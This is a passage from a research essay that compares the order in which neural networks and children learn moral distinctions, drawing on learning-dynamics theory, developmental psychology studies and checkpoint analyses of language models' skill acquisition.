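With only the rows for kindness and fairness, there are two modes, both with a singular value of 2, and the network learns them at the same time. If three features went with kindness and only one with fairness, kindness would have a singular value of about 3.5 and the network would learn it first, even though it is no broader than fairness.

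With the overall verdict added as a feature, the strongest mode (singular value √6, about 2.45) now separates the wholly good act from the wholly bad one, and a weaker mode (singular value 2) separates the two mixed acts from each other. By the formula for learning time, with ε = 0.01, the network learns these modes in about 2.2τ and 2.6τ. The gap widens if more features express the verdict, as they might in text full of praise and condemnation. So a network could learn a general difference between good and bad early even though its moral categories do not form a tree. It would have the most difficulty with kind but unfair acts, because the general mode does not represent them.

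In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2017) studied how people group moral categories. They showed 372 participants one thing a person had done and asked how likely that person was to do another, such as whether someone who cuts into a long line would also drive past an injured man. The acts included seven violations of each of the six moral foundations, along with bad manners and harmless acts such as parasailing. Earlier participants had rated the six sets of violations as almost equally wrong.

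The care, fairness, loyalty and authority foundations clustered together, along with bad manners, while liberty and sanctity stood apart. The theory's own division suggests a different grouping, with care, fairness and liberty together and loyalty, authority and sanctity together. In a follow-up, 100 participants chose which of two acts a wrongdoer was more likely to commit, in cases where the two groupings predicted different answers. About 74% of their choices fitted the observed grouping. When Landy and Bartels corrected for how common people think each violation is, the observed grouping still fitted better, but by less, and both groupings explained part of the pattern.

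These results only weakly support a tree, because Landy and Bartels assumed one as a working hypothesis and hierarchical clustering produces one from any data. They also measured what people infer about a wrongdoer's character, which may differ from how acts and moral words occur together in text. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the individualizing and binding groups as the upper branches of a moral tree.

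### When context changes what a feature counts for

Ross held that lying always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy argued that a feature can count against one act, make no difference to another and count in favor of a third. He used this to attack the assumption that every moral truth depends on a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* calls the arguments on that side powerful.

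Suppose that people rate how blameworthy four acts are, from 0 to 10. These invented ratings show how the two views differ.

| Act | Lying always counts against | Lying depends on context |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth to protect someone | 0 | 0 |
| Lying to protect someone | 3 | 0 |
| Telling the truth to humiliate someone | 5 | 5 |
| Lying to humiliate someone | 8 | 8 |

In the middle column, lying adds 3 whatever the purpose, so adding fixed weights for "lie" and "humiliate" gives every rating exactly. In the right-hand column, lying adds 3 when the purpose is to humiliate and nothing when it is to protect, so no fixed weights can reproduce all four ratings. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is present when the effect of lying changes with the purpose.

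Both columns distinguish a lie that protects from a lie that humiliates, so a probe that separates those two lies may have picked up only the difference between protecting and humiliating. Testing for an interaction also requires the two truthful acts.

Sometimes neither feature carries any information alone. It is good to keep a friend's secret about a surprise party and bad to reveal it, but bad to keep a friend's secret about a planned assault and good to reveal it. Across these four cases, keeping the secret is good half the time, and half of the actions involving an assault are good. If a linear network receives the action and the subject of the secret as separate inputs, neither correlates with the verdict, so there is no mode to learn. Saxe and colleagues list context-dependent computation among the things their linear network cannot capture. A linear network could memorize the answers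 if each complete situation had its own input, but it would then have no basis for judging a new combination. A language model is trained on too many situations to store each one separately, so its nonlinear layers have to combine the words.

A tree can accommodate an exception such as the penguin, a bird that cannot fly, by placing it on a lower branch with the birds it resembles overall. A protective lie is harder to place because it resembles other lies in one respect and other protective acts, such as hiding a refugee, in another, and its moral standing depends on the combination. Purpose also matters for jokes, secrets and promises, so the tree would have to repeat the same split on every branch, with a different effect each time.

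An additive rule could treat "lie told to protect" as a single feature with its own weight. That works for any one case, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty features make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 triples, and most of these combinations appear far less often than the features themselves. A network may well learn such distinctions late simply because it sees few examples of them.

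### Learning how far a rule reaches

Bayesian theories of learning lead to a different expectation. A Bayesian learner starts with several hypotheses and shifts its confidence between them as examples arrive. If the examples are a random sample of the cases that a rule covers, the narrowest hypothesis that fits them gains the most support. This is called the size principle. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains it with dice. A friend picks one die from a set of dice with six to ten sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting a number below six. Any of the dice could do this, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as a ten-sided one to produce that exact sequence, since (10/6)¹² ≈ 460.

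The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks people learn the limits of moral rules in this way. A rule about promises might forbid a child to break her own, or require her to minimize promise-breaking by anyone. The child's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises. If adults scold her only for breaking her own, the narrow rule is more likely to be correct.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues defended this account with experiments in which people learned unfamiliar rules from examples of violations. When every example showed someone causing a bad outcome, participants applied the rule to other ways of causing one, but not to people who failed to prevent one. They extended the rule to such omissions only after seeing omissions among the examples, as the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) recounts.

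Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single violation was enough for people to read a rule narrowly, as forbidding them to cause an outcome but not to allow it. They found that experience could change this tendency, even though it looks like an innate bias. Participants who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read a new rule the same way than participants who had learned three rules against causing one.

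Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 cartoon characters, most of them in a version with two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. In each group, about 35% wore an item such as a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group and labeled each as breaking a rule. The adults then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The size principle gives the probability of the examples, D, under a hypothesis, h, as

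p(D|h) = (1/size(h))ⁿ

where n is the number of violations. If the four violations come from a group that makes up 20% of the island, they favor a rule for that group alone by (1/0.2)⁴, or 625 to 1. If the group makes up 80%, the ratio is only about 2.4 to 1, because four violations from a large majority are hardly a coincidence.

An unbiased Bayesian learner would extend the rule to the other group less than 1% of the time in the 20% condition, 6% of the time in the 50% condition and 29% of the time in the 80% condition. Adults did so 28%, 39% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. The researchers also tested 120 children in the 20% and 80% conditions. In the 20% condition, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule 66% of the time, and seven- and eight-year-olds did so 38% of the time.

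Partington and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards broad rules from the start. But no single strength of bias fits the adult figures. If the percentages stand for degrees of confidence, the 20% condition requires starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of the broad rule, while the 80% condition requires only about 2 to 1. Adults moved in the direction the size principle predicts, but by much less.

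The bias also affects the order of learning. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 10 to 1 for a broad rule over a narrow one, and all the violations come from the half of the population that the narrow rule covers. Each violation halves those odds, so they are 5 to 1 for the broad rule after one violation and 16 to 10 for the narrow rule after four. This learner goes from broad to narrow, as Saxe's network does. Only a learner without a strong bias of this kind would start narrow.

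The size principle cannot explain all moral learning. May points out that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as not repaying a debt or forgetting a birthday, and that parents rarely spell out when a lie is acceptable. *Learning social rules* adds that people can ask what a rule is for and extend it to other cases where it serves that purpose, even if no example covered them.

### What each arrangement predicts

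Moral data may combine several of these arrangements, but each would leave different signs at successive checkpoints.

| Arrangement | Expected order | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with strong upper branches | Good against bad, then kinds of good and bad | Features of one bad act spread to other bad acts, then fade |
| Cross-cutting categories | Whichever category the text marks most strongly | Different training text changes the order |
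| Cross-cutting categories with a shared verdict | Good against bad, then separate categories | Kind but unfair acts remain hard to place after clear cases are easy |
| Context-dependent features | Single features, then combinations | The model handles "lie" and "protect" separately before it handles all four combinations with truth and humiliation |
| Narrow rules, without a bias towards broad ones | Familiar cases, then wider application | A rule reaches new kinds of cases only after examples of them appear |

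## In what order do children acquire moral distinctions?

In 1932 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children pass through two stages of moral development. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the stages with two reasons for not stealing. A younger child might say that stealing is wrong because her father says so, while an older child might say that it is wrong because she doesn't want people to steal from her.

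The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg later described six stages, which begin with avoiding punishment and can end with universal principles of justice and rights. He assigned people to stages by the reasons they gave for their judgments. *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* cites a review of 75 studies from 23 countries, which concluded that the first four stages may be universal. Critics say that Kohlberg's scheme, which he developed in the Midwestern United States in the 1950s, focuses on justice and harm to individuals and neglects concerns such as social harmony.

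Both men thought that young children confuse morality with convention. If so, a young child has a single broad category of things adults forbid, which includes both hitting a classmate and wearing pajamas to school, and divides it only later. That would be a clear case of coarse-to-fine order.

### Telling moral rules from conventions

Elliot Turiel's test is to ask children whether an act would still be wrong if nobody had forbidden it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even where no rule forbids it and adults have given permission, and they explain that hitting hurts people. The psychologist Judith Smetana reported in 1981 that three-year-olds distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Turiel's approach, called social domain theory, holds that children's knowledge of morality and of convention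 develops side by side and that neither grows out of the other.

These findings rule out a confusion between moral and conventional rules that lasts until the school years, but not a shorter one. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* examined children between the ages of two and a half and three and a half. Their protests against moral violations were stable over that year, but those against breaches of convention were not. This fits the idea that children distinguish more finely between norms as they get older. Toddlers who are too young to answer Turiel's questions might therefore still start with one broad category of forbidden things.

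According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that Turiel's definition of morality doesn't fit many non-Western societies, where people treat a much wider range of acts as moral violations. If they are right, the distinction that American preschoolers draw early may partly reflect what American adults teach them.

Yazdi (2022), in *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning*, argued that part of the problem is the test. Researchers usually give children everywhere a standard set of violations developed for Western children, although the same act may be a mere breach of manners in one country but not in another. Yazdi combined standard questions with examples tailored to each culture. Children rated how acceptable each act was on a six-point scale and judged whether it would be permissible in other circumstances,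 such as in a faraway country or where there was no rule against it. With this method, children from Canada, India, Iran and Korea all distinguished moral violations from conventional ones.

Yazdi and colleagues published this work in 2026 as *The development of morality and conventionality across cultures*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites it for the claim that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. Four countries are too few to establish that, but they differ enough to make it unlikely that the distinction is peculiar to the West. Cultures differ more on finer questions, such as whether people may use force to defend their honor or because an authority ordered it. Dorsa Amir, who led a 2026 study of cooperation among children in five societies, told Duke University that no development is free of culture.

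### Do infants prefer helpers?

If babies favor good behavior over bad, the broadest moral distinction comes first. The main evidence that they do comes from puppet shows and animations. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed the climber up and a third pushed it down. The researchers then offered the infants these two characters, and 26 of 28 reached for the one that had helped. In later versions, a puppet was trying to open a box or had dropped its ball.

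Other laboratories have had trouble getting the same result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated the box show twice with different experimenters and found no preference either time. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tried to match the original conditions more closely. They used hill videos made by Hamlin and her colleague Brandon Woo, sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions, and started the main experiment only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough. The infants split evenly between helper and hinderer, although Woo and Hamlin had found a preference with the same videos.

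Schlingloff and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 26 studies that found an overall preference for helpers, but larger effects in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in those by independent laboratories. According to the meta-analysis, researchers may also have left negative results unpublished.

The largest test so far came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) tested the hill scenario in 37 laboratories and found evidence against a preference for helpers. They concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) caution that the result is hard to interpret, because it could be due to a problem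 with the hill scenario, a problem with the method of offering infants a choice, or some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) then reported a strong result with a different scenario and measure. On a video call at home, infants watched a bear drop its ball. One rabbit always returned the ball, and another always ran off with it. Both rabbits then appeared on screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" On average, infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds and at the other rabbit for 6.6 seconds.

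| Study | Scenario | Measure | Age | Infants favoring the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) | Hill | Reaching | 6 months | 12 of 12 |
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) | Hill | Reaching | 10 months | 14 of 16 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | Hill | Reaching | 15 months | 16 of 32 |
| Woo and Hamlin, same videos | Hill | Reaching | Over 12 months | 23 of 32 |
| Woo and colleagues | Ball | Looking | 11 months | 22 of 24 |

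The 2026 experiment is small, and Hamlin took part in it, so it does not answer the concern about differences between laboratories. It makes it plausible that by 11 months infants can tell a consistent helper from a consistent hinderer, but it does not establish whether they judge the helper to be better. McMillan and colleagues point out that an infant who looks longer at something may be surprised, interested or confused, or may like it. Similarly, a probe can detect a distinction in a neural network without showing that the network uses it.

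The infants also had trouble with mixed evidence. In a second experiment, Woo and colleagues showed them two rabbits. One behaved the same way every time, and the other did the opposite four times and then the same thing once. Of 48 infants, 27 looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. On average, the infants looked at that rabbit longer, but the share of time each infant spent on it did not differ reliably from half. When the one matching act came first instead of last, the preference disappeared.

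### What people did and what they meant to do

The difference between intention and outcome is perhaps the moral distinction that psychologists have studied longest in children. Piaget told children about a well-meaning child who accidentally broke 15 cups and a badly behaved child who broke one. Six- and seven-year-olds thought the child who broke 15 was naughtier, while older children picked the one with bad intentions. Psychologists call this change the outcome-to-intent shift.

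At the Museum of Science in Boston, Cushman and colleagues studied how 293 children aged four to eight judged accidents and failed attempts to do harm. Each child heard one story of each kind. In one accident, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but hits his mother's mirror and breaks it. In one failed attempt, a boy aims at the mirror but the ball lands in the box. The researchers checked that the child knew what each boy had wanted and what had happened, then asked whether each was "a bad, naughty boy" and whether he should be punished.

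Children answered the two questions differently. These figures combine all ages and count only each child's first answer, which earlier questions could not have influenced.

| Story | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident (harm, but no bad intention) | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt (bad intention, but no harm) | 77% | 56% |

So children relied more on intention when judging naughtiness and more on harm when judging punishment, as adults do. Adults may think two reckless drivers equally wrong but still want a harsher penalty for the one who happened to hit a person instead of a tree. Four-year-olds did not separate the two judgments. The gaps for accidents and failed attempts added up to 26 percentage points at age five, and this total rose steadily to 46 points at age eight.

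Cushman and colleagues think that children first change how they judge naughtiness, and that this later changes their views on punishment. Older children were less likely than younger ones to say that an accident deserved punishment. In the answers to the first story, naughtiness judgments statistically accounted for 75% of this link with age, while punishment judgments accounted for only 28% of the link between age and naughtiness. Question order had a similarly one-sided effect. Only 30% of children would punish an accident if they had just judged whether the child in the story was naughty, compared with 52% if they were asked about punishment first. Asking about punishment first made almost no difference to naughtiness judgments. But each child took part only once, so the researchers could not observe whether any individual child changed one judgment before the other.

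If this account is right, the youngest children have a single idea of badness, which later splits into wrongness and punishability. Better memory or self-control alone would not explain this coarse-to-fine change in moral concepts, because judging whether an accident was wrong and judging whether it should be punished make similar demands on the child. The account also differs from Piaget's, in which one stage replaces another, because adults still judge partly by outcome.

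### How much depends on the question

The age at which children start to consider intention depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) repeated two well-known experiments in which young children had judged almost entirely by outcome. In one story, a girl wants to stroke an animal but accidentally hits it. The original experimenters asked, "Is it okay for her to hit the dax?" (a made-up name for the animal). Someone who thinks the girl did nothing wrong could still answer no, because hitting animals is not okay. Nobes and colleagues asked 138 children and 31 adults this type of question for half of the stories, and for the rest asked whether the person was good, bad or just okay.

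| Age group | Judged by outcome, original question | Judged by outcome, question about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 years | 97% | 46% |
| 5–6 years | 95% | 29% |
| 7–8 years | 95% | 16% |
| Adults | 98% | 12% |

Nearly all the adults "failed" the original version too, which strongly suggests that it measured something other than moral maturity. With the new wording, the youngest children gave intention and outcome about equal weight, and children from the age of five relied mainly on intention. Judgments by outcome still fell from 46% among the youngest children to 16% among the oldest, but the shift toward intention began earlier than the original experiments implied.

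Cushman's question about naughtiness was already about the person, so this criticism does not explain the change his team found. But when participants gave a punishment judgment that ignored intention, Nobes and colleagues also asked whether the character should still be punished or let off if the parents knew what the character had been trying to do. The youngest children changed 72% of these answers to fit the intention. Some children may therefore have been predicting what an ill-informed parent would do, rather than judging what the character deserved. This could explain part of the delay between naughtiness and punishment judgments in Cushman's study without any reorganization of the child's moral concepts.

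*An Earlier Role for Intent in Children's Partner Choice Versus Punishment* (Martin, Leddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that asked 166 children aged four to nine either whether to punish a character or whether to choose that character as a partner. Children counted failed attempts to do harm against a character at a younger age when choosing partners than when deciding on punishment. There is a practical reason for this, since a person's intentions usually predict future behavior better than one lucky or unlucky result. The finding also means that no single age marks when children "have" the distinction between intention and outcome.

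### A U-shaped course?

Some infant studies suggest that children distinguish intention from outcome long before age four. In one of Hamlin's experiments, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that tried to help over one that tried to hinder, but showed no preference between a successful helper and a failed one. In *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (2016), Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined such results with studies of older children. Across these ages, reliance on intention follows a U-shaped pattern, in which infants go by intention, preschoolers by outcome, and older children by intention again.

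Margoni and Surian find it implausible that children acquire a concept, lose it and then reacquire it. They propose that children have the concept throughout. Infants in these experiments only have to look or reach, whereas preschoolers have to follow a story, understand a question and hold back the obvious response to a broken mirror, which takes self-control that develops slowly. On this view, the dip in the middle of the U reflects the difficulty of the preschoolers' task.

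In *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation*, Hilton and Kuhlmeier (2019) add that infants see the events acted out, with cues such as a surprised face or a cry of "whoops", while older children usually hear a story and have to work out the intention. Preschoolers do better when they also see the events. For example, three-year-olds share more readily with a puppet that knocked over their toys by accident than with one that did it on purpose.

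The left-hand side of the U is the weak part of this argument. Margoni and Surian acknowledge that they rely on a generous reading of the infant studies, and the 37-laboratory experiment has since made that reading harder to defend. Without the infant data, the evidence shows a gradual rise in the weight children give to intention rather than a U.

Cushman and colleagues suggest a different way to reconcile the evidence. In their first stories, about 70% of children at every age condemned failed attempts, and only judgments of accidents changed with age. They think that young children have something like a detector for bad acts, which responds when someone tries to push a person over, even if the push misses. It doesn't respond when there is no bad act, so it gives children no reason to excuse an accident. To excuse one, a child needs a general concept of wrongness in which the lack of a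 bad intention counts in someone's favor. The detector might respond to malice in general or only to particular acts, such as pushing and breaking things. If it responds only to particular acts, this part of moral development runs from the specific to the general, the reverse of coarse-to-fine.

Children refine their idea of an accident as they grow older. Hilton and Kuhlmeier describe a 1988 experiment in which three-year-olds already blamed people less for unforeseeable accidents than for deliberate harm. Only six- and seven-year-olds also blamed people less for accidents they should have foreseen.

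### Which moral words come first

Laboratory studies usually test one kind of moral concern at a time, with a method suited to a particular age, so their results are hard to compare. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied a single measure to five moral foundations. The data came from CHILDES, a large public collection of transcribed conversations between children and their caretakers. The sample included about 385,000 utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six and 626,000 by their caretakers.

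The researchers began with a dictionary of roughly 2,000 words associated with the foundations. Many of these words are ambiguous. "Fair," for example, can describe a way of sharing sweets or a place with rides. So the researchers grouped utterances by similarity of meaning, asked people to judge whether each of 1,371 utterances was morally relevant, and used those judgments to label the rest automatically. They then counted how often each foundation came up at each age.

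Care and harm made up more than 95% of one-year-olds' moral language, in words such as "help", "hug" and "hurt". Fairness and cheating grew to more than 10% by age six, and authority reached 5% by age five. Loyalty never rose above 2%. The overall order was care, fairness, purity, authority and loyalty, with moral disgust last. The individualizing foundations (care and fairness) appeared before the binding ones (purity, authority and loyalty), with some uncertainty about purity. Almost all the purity utterances were religious, with words like "praying" and "church", and the transcripts do not show which families were religious. Children said "dirty" early and often, but nearly always meant physical dirt.

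These counts measure what children talk about, which is only indirect evidence of the distinctions they can draw. A toddler who says "help me" wants something but is not necessarily evaluating anyone. The difference is clearest for authority. Ramezani and colleagues review other research in which children as young as 16 months anticipated that their mothers would forbid certain actions, although children that age rarely use authority words.

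The caretakers' speech followed a similar order, though adults talked more about fairness and dirt, and children talked more about cheating. Children also tended to mention fairness in the negative, as in "it's not fair". Ramezani and colleagues checked whether fairness words are simply easier to learn than loyalty words, and found no significant difference in the ages at which children typically learn them. But the similarity between children and adults leaves open whether children talk about care first because it matters most to them or because they hear about it most. If the second explanation is right, one could predict the order from the speech children hear, much as the theory of modes predicts a network's learning from its training data.

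Ramezani and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the labeled conversations and tested them on adult material, including tweets and Reddit comments. The classifiers identified moral foundations better than chance. They mostly erred by labeling binding foundations as individualizing ones. This may merely reflect how common care was in the training examples. If so, it shows that a text learner can reproduce the imbalance of its data.

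### How far children go from coarse to fine

Several changes fit a coarse-to-fine order. Children seem to start with a single notion of badness and later separate wrongness from punishability. They also come to distinguish accidents that someone could have prevented from those that nobody could. The experiment with invented groups of ribbon-wearers also fits this order, because younger children applied the rule more broadly than older ones. All of these changes happen between about ages three and eight, when children already have a good deal of moral knowledge.

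The distinction between moral and conventional rules fits a coarse-to-fine order less well. It is fairly abstract, yet children draw it at about the earliest age they can be questioned. It may split off from a broader sense of what is forbidden before the age of three, but there is little evidence from that period. The infant studies would supply a very broad starting point if they were reliable, but even the best of them shows only that babies look longer at one of two puppets. The sequence from care to loyalty in children's speech is an order among separate categories rather than a division of broad categories into finer ones.

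Some later moral development consists of combining distinctions the child already has. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children become more willing to make exceptions to general principles between preschool age and later childhood. For example, they accept that it is sometimes all right to share things unequally or not to help a person in need. A four-year-old may understand both need and equality without being able to weigh one against the other. This resembles learning single features first and combinations later.

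Other late changes involve no new moral distinction. Young people who learn how institutions produce inequality tend to support redistribution more, because they apply their existing concern for fairness to new facts. Young people also take up concerns that were not part of their earlier morality, such as political rights or divine commands.

### Comparing children with networks

No single test works for children of every age, whereas one probe works at every checkpoint. Psychologists measure looking in infants, sharing in toddlers and answers to questions in schoolchildren, so the method often changes with the age of the children. Most of the experiments also compare different children at different ages. They cannot easily follow the same infants over time, because a measure that works for a group may be uninformative about any one baby. McMillan and colleagues note that this makes it hard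 to tell whether early behavior predicts later development.

Children's memory, self-control and understanding of other people's beliefs also improve between the ages of three and eight, and any of these changes could determine when a moral distinction becomes visible. A language model, however, keeps the same number of layers and the same hidden state size throughout pretraining. If it learns a distinction late, the cause must be something other than a change in architecture, such as its data or the way its weights change.

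Finally, children learn from experience as well as words. They hit and get hit, and adults encourage or disapprove before the child can follow an explanation. What children hear also changes as they grow. In Ramezani and colleagues' transcripts, caretakers spoke in longer sentences to older children. A language model typically trains on shuffled text, with simple stories and legal arguments mixed together from the first steps. Part of the order in which children acquire moral distinctions may come from the order in which adults present the world to them, and shuffled text lacks that ordering.

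## Do language models learn skills in the same order from one model to the next?

Different language models learn English grammar in much the same order, even though they train on shuffled text. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tested small models at successive checkpoints on 67 grammatical contrasts, with a thousand minimal pairs for each. One pair contrasts the correct "Galileo had talked to Bell" with the incorrect "This car had talked to Bell". The model succeeds if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

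From early in training onward, models with different random starting weights did well and badly on the same contrasts. Scores from a larger and a smaller version of GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 at points where the two predicted text equally well. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the starting weights, but the effect shrank as training continued. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words had a different pattern of successes from neural models, even those with the same average accuracy. The order therefore depends partly on the type of learner.

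### Models and children's language stages

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, asked whether models pass through the same stages as children. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds and gave them 96 language tests every 100 training steps. For each test, they recorded when a model reached 90% of its final accuracy. On the 64 tests where all the models ended above chance, the order in which two models reached this point had an average correlation of 0.74.

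The skills developed in parallel at different speeds, much as the modes do in Saxe's equations. About 95% of the tests improved within the first 300 steps, including those that the models mastered last. A fine moral distinction that passes its threshold late may therefore have been developing all along.

Evanson and her co-authors compared the models with children, using recordings of 54 Hebrew speakers aged between 18 months and almost six years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses. The researchers chose one English test of verb agreement to represent each stage, and 46 of the 48 models learned the three in the children's order. Three tests have six possible orders, so about eight models would have matched by chance.

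The match is less impressive than it seems, because the models reached the third stage with a shortcut. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" correctly by matching the verb to "lady", the nearest noun, although the subject is "cat". When Evanson and colleagues looked only at sentences where the two nouns called for different verb forms, the models did no better than chance on relative clauses.

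Comparisons of vocabulary also give little reason to expect models to learn in the same order as children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that the order in which models learn words did not help predict the age at which children learn them, once the prediction included each word's frequency, concreteness and word class. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports another difference in its title. The order of children's moral development is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do.

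### Ninety-one tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of skills than grammar. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis holds that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French, naming a country's capital and working out whom "she" refers to. Another 38 tasks are composite, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the answer backwards.

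The comparison covered ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from within the first trillion tokens of training. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly, and defined a skill's onset as the first checkpoint with more than 80% of answers correct.

To compare two models, they ranked the tasks by onset in each and calculated the Spearman correlation. Without ties, it is

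ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the difference between a task's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1 and unrelated orders give about 0. If two models learn four tasks in the same order except that the last two trade places, ρ is 0.8.

The correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. That average is high, but with 91 tasks it still means that a task's rank typically differs by about 16 places between two models. Copying came first in almost every model, followed by changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally many harder tasks.

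Size seems to affect the order in which models learn skills more than family does. The order for OLMo-2 1B correlated more strongly with that for Pythia 1.4B (0.92), which has a different developer and different training text, than with that for the larger OLMo-2 13B (0.72). The orders for Amber and Crystal, which are the same size, correlated at 0.87, even though Amber trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more computer code.

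These figures are harder to interpret for two reasons. Tasks that a model never learned were all tied for last place, so two small models that fail at the same tasks will agree on that part of the ranking even if they learned the other tasks in different orders. Some tests also have only 10 or 20 questions, so one or two lucky answers can shift a task's measured onset by a whole checkpoint.

### A fixed score or a share of the best score

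The result depends heavily on the definition of onset. In a further analysis of nine models, Liu and colleagues compared fixed thresholds with thresholds set at a fraction of each model's best score on the task.

| Onset is the first checkpoint with | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
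| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Suppose a large model eventually translates 96% of words correctly and a small one 12%. Half of its best score is 48% for the large model and 6% for the small one, which might reach 6% with a few lucky guesses. Liu and colleagues think this is why agreement drops. In their view, a fixed threshold marks the point where a skill starts to work, and that point is what models share.

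The similar order across models could mainly reflect which tasks are hard for all of them. Models will tend to cross 80% early on a task where they all end up near 100%, and they will cross it late or never on a task where they all end up near 80%. A fixed threshold therefore mixes up when models learn a task with how hard it is.

The relative measure still shows some agreement between models. Evanson's team also used a share of the final score and found a correlation of 0.74, but their models had the same size and training text. In Liu's further analysis, the correlations at half of the best score were between 0.75 and 0.87 among the three Pythia models, which trained on the same collection of text, but only 0.43 to 0.58 among the three OLMo-2 models. So the order in which skills become usable is fairly stable across models, but the order in which they approach their own best scores is stable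 only among some closely related models.

### Parts and combinations

Under the hypothesis, a model should never learn a composite task before its parts. This was usually true, holding in 54 of 76 cases. In the other 22 cases (29%), the model learned the composite task before one of its two parts (19 cases) or before both (three cases).

All three cases where a composite task came before both of its parts involved giving a first letter. The wording of the tests may explain this. The example for the simple task uses a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree"), whereas the composite tasks start from a single word, which may be easier.

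Some of the regularity also follows from arithmetic. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. If a skill counts as learned at 80% accuracy, the model will seem to learn the steps before the combination, even if it has nothing more to learn about combining them. Likewise, a model that handles "lie" and "protect" separately before it handles them together might just be making separate errors on each concept.

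### Predicting a learning curve

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how a composite task would improve over training without looking at its scores. For nearly all the models, they averaged the hidden states at the point where the model was about to answer, using only questions that it went on to answer correctly. Each task became one list of numbers, *v*. They measured the similarity of two tasks as

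K = exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones, with σ setting how fast it falls. The predicted accuracy at each moment is a weighted sum of the new task's similarities to the other tasks, with weights that fit those tasks' known curves.

The predictions covered 26 composite tasks and excluded those whose curves were almost flat, mainly ones that involve spelling backwards. Depending on the model, the squared correlation between predicted and real curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, and the typical error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. In OLMo-2 7B, the prediction for translating French words into English capitals was almost perfect (0.99), and it could draw on a very similar task, translating Spanish words into English capitals. The prediction for translating English words into French capitals was much worse (0.51).

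Predicting from simple tasks alone raised the typical error by 13.5 points on average, but changed the squared correlation much less. The squared correlation can be high when a predicted curve has the right shape, even if the curve is too high or too low. So the simple tasks are a decent guide to when the model improves at a combination, but not to how well it eventually does.

This is a weaker kind of predictability than deriving an order from the training data in advance. The method fills in a missing curve after the fact, and it needs the curves of similar tasks from the same training run and a model that can already do the task.

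### Tracking features inside the model

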